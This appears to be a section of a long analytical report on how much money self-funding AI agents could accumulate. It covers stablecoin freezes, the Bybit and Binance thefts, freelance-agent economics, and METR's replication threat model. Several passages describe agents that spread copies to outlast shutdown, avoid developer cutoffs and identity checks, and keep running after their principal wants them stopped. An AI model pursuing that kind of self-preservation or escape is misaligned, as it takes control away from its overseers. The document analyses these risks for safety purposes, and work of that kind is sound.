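Tether, which issues the largest stablecoin, USDT, blocked five Ethereum addresses this way on 9 November 2026. The addresses held about 24.35 million USDT, and all five entries appeared in the same block of transactions, according to EconoTimes' *Tether Blocks Five Ethereum Addresses Holding 24.35 Million USDT* (2026).

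Tether can also destroy frozen tokens and issue replacements to somebody else, such as the victim of a theft, without the private key. If an agent had the only copy of a key, its principal could in theory recover the money this way, provided a court accepted the principal's claim and ordered the issuer to act. An agent with sole control of a key therefore has weaker control over its stablecoins than over its bitcoin.

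Bitcoin and ether have no issuer that can block an address. A court can order a person to hand over a key, or an exchange to hand over a customer's coins, but it can't produce a valid signature itself. Some networks built on top of Ethereum allow more intervention. The Security Council of Arbitrum, a layer 2 network, used its emergency powers to recover $30 million linked to the Binance theft (Brooks, 2026, *Arbitrum's $30M Recovery Exposes Centralization Risks*).

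### What the GENIUS Act requires

Under the GENIUS Act, which became US law on 18 July 2025, only approved companies will be able to issue dollar stablecoins for payments in the United States. These companies must be able to seize, freeze or destroy tokens when they receive a "lawful order", which can come from a court or a federal agency. US exchanges may not offer a foreign issuer's stablecoin unless that issuer can and will obey such orders too. Approved companies must also back every token with cash or other safe assets, such as short-term government debt, and may not pay holders interest.

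The GENIUS Act takes effect on 18 January 2027. Under the Act, the starting date is 18 months after it became law or 120 days after the main federal regulators issue their final rules, whichever comes first (OCC, 2026). The regulators missed a separate one-year deadline for writing the rules, according to PYMNTS's *OCC Races the Clock to Finish GENIUS Act Stablecoin Rules*. The OCC was the first federal banking agency to finish, on 21 October 2026, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *OCC Finalizes GENIUS Act Rule for Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuers* (2026). By then, the 120 days would have run into February, so the 18-month date applies.

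The OCC's rule requires issuers to test whether their reserves would still cover all their tokens under stress, such as a sharp rise in interest rates. This should make it safer for an agent to keep its savings in stablecoins. But because of the ban on interest, an agent with $50,000 in stablecoins gives up $2,000 a year if a bank account would pay 4%. The OCC will decide whether particular indirect rewards break the ban as it reviews applications and supervises issuers.

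The rule leaves out money laundering and sanctions, which the OCC will address separately with the Treasury, according to *OCC Issues Final Rule Implementing GENIUS Act Stablecoin Framework* (2026). Federal agencies published three relevant proposals during 2026:

- In April, FinCEN and the Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, proposed that issuers must be able to block illegal transfers between any two holders, even if neither is the issuer's customer (Orrick's *FinCEN and OFAC Propose Rule for Payment Stablecoin Issuers* (2026)).
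- In June, FinCEN and the banking agencies proposed that issuers identify only the customers who deal with them directly. They thought it unfeasible to check everyone who holds the tokens, as Sanneh (2026), in *Treasury, agencies propose KYC rule for stablecoin issuers*, reports.
- In August, the Treasury proposed extending liability under the Act to exchanges (Sanneh (2026), in *Treasury stablecoin proposal casts broad compliance net*).

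Under the April and June proposals, an agent could hold stablecoins without the issuer knowing who or what it was, until somebody obtained an order against its wallet. WilmerHale's *Treasury Announces Proposed Rule to Implement the GENIUS Act’s Requirements* (2026) notes that an issuer would have to freeze only wallets it could identify with "reasonable particularity". An order to freeze all wallets controlled by AI agents would probably fail this test, because nothing on the blockchain marks such wallets. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) says that the two Treasury offices discuss the duty to block transactions mainly in connection with sanctions.

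### How much issuers have frozen

Tether freezes far more money than Circle. By April 2026, Tether had helped freeze more than $4.4 billion in over 2,300 cases, about half of it in connection with US authorities. The analytics firm AMLBot put Circle's total from 2023 to late 2025 at $109 million, and Tether's at roughly 30 times as much, according to The Block's *Tether freezes $182 million in USDT tied to five Tron addresses*. Circle's policy of freezing funds mainly when the law requires it probably explains part of the gap.

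ForkLog reports a lower estimate from Elliptic, another analytics firm, that stablecoin issuers had blacklisted about 5,700 wallets holding around $2.5 billion by the end of 2025. Whichever estimate is right, the total is a small share of the $320 billion of stablecoins in circulation.

Few owners get a freeze lifted. EMM Legal's *Can Frozen USDT Be Challenged?* says that Tether blacklisted 4,858 addresses in 12 months and froze over $2.24 billion, an average of about $461,000 per address. Only 3.6% of the addresses on Tether's blacklist have ever come off it, and Tether destroyed more than half of the USDT frozen in 2025.

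### What became of Bybit's $1.5 billion

On 21 February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion from Bybit, nearly all of it in ether and tokens based on ether. The FBI blamed North Korea within days. The first addresses to receive the money were public, and exchanges and analytics firms around the world were watching them, so the theft is a good test of how well these controls work against a capable opponent.

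Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, published running totals during the first two months:

| Date | Still traceable | Gone dark | Frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March 2025 | 77% | 20% | 3% |
| 20 March 2025 | 88.9% | 7.6% | 3.5% |
| 21 April 2025 | 68.6% | 27.6% | 3.8% |

Money has "gone dark" when investigators can no longer follow it. The fall in March suggests that they sometimes find it again, but they lost track of much more afterwards. The Defiant's *Over 60% of Assets Stolen in Bybit’s $1.5 Billion Hack* reports that Bybit's tracking website later showed that over 60% of the money, more than $868 million, had gone dark.

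By August 2026, Bybit had recovered about $48.4 million, or 3.2% of the total (Bybit, 2026). More than 28 exchanges and other firms had frozen another $30.5 million, or 2%. Much of the recovered money probably came back in the first days, when the team behind one of the ether-based tokens helped recover about $43 million.

In April 2025, investigators could still trace more than two-thirds of the money, but less than 4% of it was frozen. To seize ether, they needed it to reach a firm that would cooperate.

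Bybit has also sued North Korea in a US court and won a preliminary injunction that bars anyone holding identified stolen assets from moving them. Exchanges will normally comply with such an order, though North Korean hackers won't. German authorities have shut down eXch, an exchange allegedly used to launder some of the money. More of the stolen money may still be found, since the blockchain's records don't expire. The published totals don't show how much of the missing money the thieves have been able to spend.

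### A larger theft, with more stablecoins

On 29 October 2026, hackers took about $6.36 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. TRM Labs' *North Korea Steals USD 6.36 Billion From Binance* (2026) attributes the theft to TraderTraitor, the North Korean operation that the FBI had blamed for the Bybit theft.

| | Bybit | Binance |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen | About $1.5 billion | About $6.4 billion |
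| Frozen | $30.5 million (2%) | $2.85 billion (44%) |
| Recovered | $48.4 million (3%) | Not confirmed |
| Figures from | August 2026 | November 2026 |

The kind of token explains most of why so much more of the Binance money was frozen. Differences in skill are an unlikely explanation if the same hackers carried out both thefts. *How Circle and Tether Froze Billions From the Binance Hack* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that Tether froze more than 1.5 billion USDT and Circle froze $823 million in USDC. Together, these amounts make up about four-fifths of everything frozen. Circle's amount alone is more than seven times what AMLBot had counted for the company since 2023.

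In the Binance theft, the thieves moved most of the money in about 20 minutes, and the token issuers also acted quickly. Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026), which takes its times from TRM Labs, reports that Tether first froze tokens 37 minutes after the main transfers and Circle did so three minutes later. The two companies had blocked about $2.4 billion within roughly an hour (EconoTimes' *Tether and Circle Froze About $2.4 Billion in Binance Theft Funds* (2026)). Ordinary cases probably take much longer, because somebody has to notice the crime, trace the money and persuade the issuer to act or get a court order.

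Nobody could do the same to the thieves' ether and bitcoin, which were worth about $2.4 billion. On 22 November, wallets linked to the attack still held $2.35 billion, according to Radar Digital's *Binance hack* (2026). Binance promised to cover its customers' losses and has set aside more than $6.34 billion to do so, according to The Korea Times' *What to know about the $6.3 bil. hack on Binance* (2026).

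Elliptic found no evidence that AI agents had made any of the decisions about moving the stolen money through some 12,000 wallets (Radar Digital's *Binance* (2026)).

### An agent that nobody suspects

In both thefts the victim raised the alarm at once, but nobody has a reason to report an agent that earns its money honestly. The GENIUS Act doesn't forbid software from holding stablecoins, and an issuer normally freezes an address because of a crime, a sanction or a court order. An agent with $5,000 from selling data could well run for years without anyone looking at its wallet.

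Freezing therefore limits what an agent can do with stolen money much more than how much it can save. That makes it a reasonable safeguard against theft, but a weaker one against an agent that lawfully builds up money and uses it to keep running after its principal wants it to stop. In that case, the principal would need to know the wallet's address and persuade a court that the money belongs to them.

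An honest agent could still receive tainted tokens, or a customer could falsely accuse it of fraud. If an issuer then froze the wallet, the agent would need an identifiable person to explain where the money came from and, if necessary, go to court, even if the wallet had worked for years without one.

### How much an off-ramp is worth

An agent needs an off-ramp only for things it can't buy with tokens, or can buy more cheaply with bank money. Suppose its model costs $300 a month from the developer but $330 from a reseller that takes stablecoins. Cashing out saves $30 a month, which would pay for at most an hour of a principal's time at the rate used earlier. If the agent spent $100,000 a month, the same 10% mark-up would cost it $10,000, and finding a principal would be well worth it.

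Off-ramps therefore matter most to agents with a lot of money, which would also have trouble spending it in tokens. Agents have probably spent roughly a million dollars in total through x402, where most sellers offer small digital services. Allen and colleagues see promise in cryptocurrency for payments by agents, but say it "lacks significant traction in the payments sector".

This could change as more sellers accept stablecoins. If a large cloud company and a leading AI developer both accepted them without asking for identification, an agent could pay nearly all its running costs without using a bank. It would then lose little even if strict exchanges kept it from cashing out.

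Those sellers would still need bank money for wages and taxes, and the exchanges they used to get it would screen their tokens. A careful seller would therefore have reason to refuse payment from a wallet with a suspicious history. An honest agent could pass the seller's check without showing a passport, which an exchange would have required from the agent's principal. Wider acceptance would thus help agents with lawful income more than it would help thieves.

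It would also leave agents more dependent on issuers, since more of their money would stay in stablecoins for longer. An agent could avoid this by holding ether, but its bills would still be in dollars. If it held $1,800 in ether to cover six months of bills at $300 a month and ether's price halved, it would have enough for three months.

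## How much an agent could accumulate

An agent with a wallet and a way to cash out still has to earn more than it spends. A freelance agent that uses today's best model would save about $130 a year under cautious assumptions. Thousands of copies with no rivals could together make about $170 million a year if the assumptions are very favourable. Most of the difference comes from how often clients hire the agent.

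### When an agent pays its own way

Qu and colleagues express the break-even condition as a formula, which in words is:

expected revenue ≥ inference + tools + cloud + transactions + retries

Both sides cover the same period, such as a month. Inference is the cost of running the model, cloud is the cost of servers and storage, and retries are the cost of failed attempts.

Suppose clients hire an agent for ten projects a month. It uses Claude Fable 5.2, whose work passes 41.3% of the time, and each attempt costs $26.54, the lower of the two figures used earlier. At $600 per accepted project, less a 10% platform fee, the agent takes in $2,230. It spends $265 on the model, more than half of it ($156) on projects that clients reject, and $10 on a small server, which leaves $1,955.

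Heavier use of the model could eliminate the agent's profit. *Fable 5 Goes Paid* (Park, 2026) quotes the developer Simon Willison, who used $110.42 worth of tokens in one day of testing Fable 5. At Fable 5.2's prices, which are 20% lower, the same use every day would cost about $2,650 a month, more than the agent's revenue. A weaker model can be much cheaper. Qu and colleagues cite MiniMax M2.5, whose developer reports a running cost of about $1 an hour in some set-ups, or about $730 for a month of continuous use.

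The best models are also getting cheaper. Fable 5 cost $50 per million output tokens, less than half the price of its predecessor Mythos Preview, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic now charges $40 for Fable 5.2. Every agent that uses the model benefits from the lower price, so competition may lead them to pass much of the saving on to clients.

Some work sells for so little that even a cheap model's price matters. Qu and colleagues mention a developer whose agent published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, or about 10 cents a post. At Fable 5.2's price, 10 cents buys 2,500 output tokens, or somewhat under 2,000 words, so a longer post would lose money.

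### Four levels of independence

Breaking even takes an agent to the second of Qu and colleagues' four levels:

| Level | What the agent can do | What stops it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Carry out long tasks with a sponsor's accounts and money | The sponsor ends the program or cancels its access |
| 2. Self-funding | Control its own income and cover its costs | The host shuts down its machine or closes its account |
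| 3. Persistent through copies | Start copies of itself on other machines | Hosts remove copies faster than the agent starts them |
| 4. Fully self-sovereign | Also change its strategy, tools and code as conditions change | No single company or person |

The agents that run Andon Labs' shops and those that trade in Robinhood accounts are at Level 1. At Level 3, an agent that loses 100 copies a month has to start more than 100 new ones a month for the total to keep growing. Each replacement costs money, so frequent shutdowns can bankrupt a group of copies even if some are never caught.

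In April 2026, Qu and colleagues saw no fully self-sovereign agents and gave several reasons. One was that the best agent completed only 2.5% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, a figure that Fable 5.2's 41.3% has overtaken. Their other reasons have held up better:

- Few tests measure revenue and costs together, so an agent with a high success rate may still lose money.
- Agents build on their own earlier output, and a small error at the start of a long job can spoil the rest.
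- An agent that rewrites its own instructions or tools may break something that used to work.

Make Me a Million-Bench, the Andon Labs test in which all 15 websites have lost money so far, partly fills the first gap.

### From one copy to thousands

A simple model can show how much an agent might accumulate by reinvesting its profits. In both cases below, clients accept 41.3% of the work, the platform takes 10%, and each copy of the agent needs a server that costs $10 a month. A new copy costs $2,000 to set up, mainly because it has to do low-paid jobs to get its first good ratings.

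| | Cautious case | Favourable case |
|---|---|---|
| Projects per copy | 2.17 a quarter | 10 a month |
| Starting price of accepted work | $400 | $600 |
| Model cost per attempt | $120 | $26.54 |
| One copy's profit in a year | $129 | About $23,500 |

The $120 is the earlier upper figure of $150, adjusted to Fable 5.2's prices. The number of projects in the cautious case comes from the Upwork freelancers in Siddiq and Zhang's sample.

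The cautious agent would need more than 15 years to save $2,000 for a second copy. If prices fell by 10%, to $360, it would make no profit. These figures exclude the cost of bidding for work, which could easily cause a loss even if prices didn't fall.

In the favourable case, the number of copies almost doubles every month at first, so the size of the market soon matters. Clients spent about $3.89 billion through Upwork in the four quarters to September 2026. This total combines figures from Upwork's 2025 results (2026), its second-quarter results (2026) and its third-quarter earnings call (2026).

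An agent couldn't do all of this work. If 61% of the spending goes to fixed-price contracts, the same as their share of contracts in Siddiq and Zhang's data, and agents can do 41.3% of that work well enough, about $979 million a year is left. At $600 each, that is about 136,000 projects a month. The model assumes that the price falls by 1% for every 1% of these projects that the copies take.

| Month | Copies | Price of accepted work | Combined monthly profit |
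|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | $600 | $1,955 |
| 6 | 60 | $599 | $116,500 |
| 12 | 3,360 | $539 | $5.8 million |
| 15 | 17,700 | $277 | $13.4 million |
| 18 | 28,800 | $75 | Under $0.1 million |

Combined profit is highest with about 14,400 copies, which would make $14.1 million a month, or about $170 million a year. An owner who controlled all the copies would stop adding more at that point. If each copy reinvested its own profit, the copies would keep multiplying until none of them made a profit. Rivals running their own agents would also drive profits to zero.

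The favourable case is therefore close to an upper limit for this platform. It assumes that clients hire each copy almost 14 times as often as they hire the freelancers in the sample. At the peak, the copies would take in $241 million a year before fees, as much as 44,500 average Upwork clients spend. Upwork would surely notice activity on that scale. The assumed 10% fee may also be too low, since Upwork's revenue from all sources is about a fifth of what clients spend.

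The market is also shrinking, as clients spent about 10% less in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. But selling through software has become easier, because Upwork launched a connection in August that lets freelancers submit proposals and finished work from inside AI tools.

An agent could also sell on other platforms or run online shops, so $170 million isn't a limit on its total earnings. But if one agent can easily enter a channel, others can too.

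If a high-end graphics processor costs $3 an hour to rent, $170 million would pay for about 6,500 of them for a year. The cautious agent's $129 would pay for one for 43 hours. In 2024, Epoch AI projected that the largest training runs for frontier models would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. The favourable group of copies would take about six years to save $1 billion.

### How METR's threat model changed

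Some early estimates were much higher. *Autonomous replication and adaptation*, a 2023 post by a member of the team that became METR, tried to make the threshold for these abilities more concrete. A system would have to earn more than its upkeep and give each copy roughly the resources it started with. The post suggested that such a system could control billions of dollars if it captured a fraction of the cybercrime or outsourcing industry.

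Nobody can test that in a laboratory, so the post made several simplifying assumptions:

- A system that can go from one copy to a few can also go to many.
- It only has to be plausibly able to withstand attempts to shut it down.
- The world changes only moderately, for example when a website closes or a few banks tighten their checks.
- Conditions are generally favourable wherever a real test would be unsafe or impractical.

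The post proposed sample tasks too, such as building a booking website for an Upwork client, based on an advertisement that offered about $2,000.

These assumptions are sensible for a safety test because they make the test less likely to miss a dangerous system, but they are a poor guide to income. In the favourable case above, increasing the number of copies from one to 60 hardly affects the price, but increasing it from 60 to 28,800 cuts the price by almost 90%.

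*We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, a 2024 post from a French AI safety centre, argues that agents able to copy themselves and adapt are a serious threat in their own right and could appear suddenly. If a graphics processor costs $1 an hour, an agent that earns slightly less will run out of money, while one that earns slightly more can pay for itself and eventually for copies. The post predicts that the number of copies would level off at some point, but that by then they might be very hard to remove.

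A commenter on the post objects that the idea began mainly as a benchmark. Replication is easier to measure than other dangers and roughly correlates with them, so a model that can replicate itself deserves closer attention even if replication isn't the main worry.

METR later evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, in late 2025, and concluded that GPT-5 and models that improved on it only incrementally were unlikely to pose the risk it calls "rogue replication". That conclusion provides little evidence about the models of late 2026, which complete many times more freelance projects.

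In METR's *June 2026 progress report*, agents could recreate complex programs without seeing the original code, a task that would take people weeks. They did much worse when they needed strategic judgement, stealth or an understanding of what an opponent would do. An agent that only sells data may rarely need these skills, but one that somebody is trying to shut down would need all of them.

### Whether self-funding agents are near

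Qu and colleagues call self-sovereign agents "a near-term possibility". Their best argument is that an agent could make money in just one narrow field, or only some of the time, and live on its savings in between. As models improve and get cheaper, more kinds of work become profitable.

They also expect people to build such agents. A developer who wants profit may prefer an agent that doesn't depend on any one platform, since a platform can suspend the agent's account. Others may release one as an experiment, much as Bitcoin's creator did with Bitcoin, even if it makes no profit.

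The jump from 2.5% to 41.3% on freelance projects supports this view. In the favourable case, a copy earns about $2.70 an hour after costs, well above the $1 in the 2024 post's example. In the cautious case it earns about 1.5 cents, and the real-world tests of online businesses are closer to that. Qu and colleagues acknowledge that most existing attempts rely on a single source of income, typically memecoins, which a platform could cut off by changing its policy.

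A second comment under the 2024 post points out that companies will be able to do all this before agents can do it alone. If an agent can pay for its own computers, somebody can run the same agent as a business, keep the profit and rent more computers. The business has a bank account and can send a person to deal with problems. Competition from such businesses would probably remove much of the profit before an independent agent arrived, but they could also leave behind cheap, well-tested software for running such an agent.

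### What might keep the sums small

Others could accept that an agent can fund itself and still expect it to stay poor, because identity checks, shutdowns and competition all get harder to avoid as it grows. One copy with a willing principal may never have a problem, but each additional copy is another chance of attracting a complaint. Even in the favourable case, a copy has to last a little over a month to earn back its $2,000 set-up cost.

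An agent also depends on its model. If it rents one of the best models, the developer can cut off its access, and very few other companies offer one of similar quality. If it runs a downloadable model on its own computers, no developer can cut it off, but it has to compete with agents that use better models.

Qu and colleagues reply that central control affects how common such agents are, but doesn't prevent them from existing. An agent can spread its copies across companies and countries, and legal threats don't deter a developer who has lost interest or can't be found. They argue that even a few agents could matter, because malware was also rare at first and still had lasting effects.

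An agent could fund itself without accumulating much money. One that uses a cheap model can keep running on less than $1,000 a month, and it could do so for years without ever having enough money to expand.

Companies and regulators can also limit what agents can access. According to a summary of *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish an AI system's capability from its power, and include "least privilege" among the ways to control that power. Least privilege is a computer security rule that a program should have access only to what its task requires. A bookkeeping agent, for instance, could read invoices but not pay them.

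Like the spending limits described earlier, least privilege works however clever the agent is. But somebody has to set the limit, and a developer who deliberately gives an agent its own wallet won't. Least privilege therefore works well for companies' own agents but does little about those that worry Qu and colleagues. Narayanan and Kapoor also favour resilience over trying to stop the technology from spreading. Resilience here would mean preparing suppliers and payment companies to cope with a badly behaved agent.

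### What money is worth without a court

A more basic objection is that money is of limited use to anyone who can't lawfully own it. If an agent pays $1 million in advance for computing power and the supplier delivers nothing, only its principal can sue.

Money also can't replace the people who produce what it buys. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra describes "self-sufficient" AI as systems that run their own factories, mines, chip plants and power stations and could continue if all humans died. An agent with $1 million in tokens is far from self-sufficient, because it needs many people to keep working and to accept its payments.

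An agent can do a lot without being able to sue if it buys in small amounts. If it rents a server by the hour and pays for each hour in advance, a dishonest supplier can steal only an hour's rent. People also buy plenty of things from sellers they would never bother to sue. Legal ownership matters much more for a ten-year data centre lease, because neither side will commit that much money without a contract it can enforce.

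Qu and colleagues discuss giving such agents a limited legal personality, as companies have. Somebody harmed by an agent could then sue it, and the law could require it to carry insurance. They see a risk that developers would use this status to avoid responsibility. Their preferred version would keep people liable if they helped deploy the agent or profited from it. It would also let authorities freeze or seize the agent's funds, so an agent might gain the right to own money while its savings became easier to take.

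### $1,000, $1 million and $1 billion

At $1,000, the first constraint is finding customers. An agent would earn this much in about 16 days in the favourable case and almost eight years in the cautious one. Banks and stablecoin issuers have little reason to care about such a small sum, and a principal can easily cover it.

Identity checks are the first obstacle to accumulating $1 million. An agent that made $1,700 a year from each freelance account, the top of the earlier range, would need about 590 verified accounts to earn that much in a year. One company could sell the same work through a single account, but then the platform or the bank could stop all of its income with one refusal. Holding the money is easier, because a self-custody wallet has no balance limit.

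At $1 billion, the first limit is competition. That sum is more than a quarter of what clients spend on Upwork in a year, and rivals would enter long before one agent earned that much. Trading would also be limited, because large orders move prices. The exceptionally good strategy described earlier could make at most $26,000 a day in one stock, so an agent would need about 150 equally good strategies, each in a different stock, to make $1 billion in a year.

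An agent that somehow had $1 billion would also be hard to overlook. If it kept the money in stablecoins, the issuers could freeze the funds. To spend the money on a data centre, it would need a person or company to sign the contracts.
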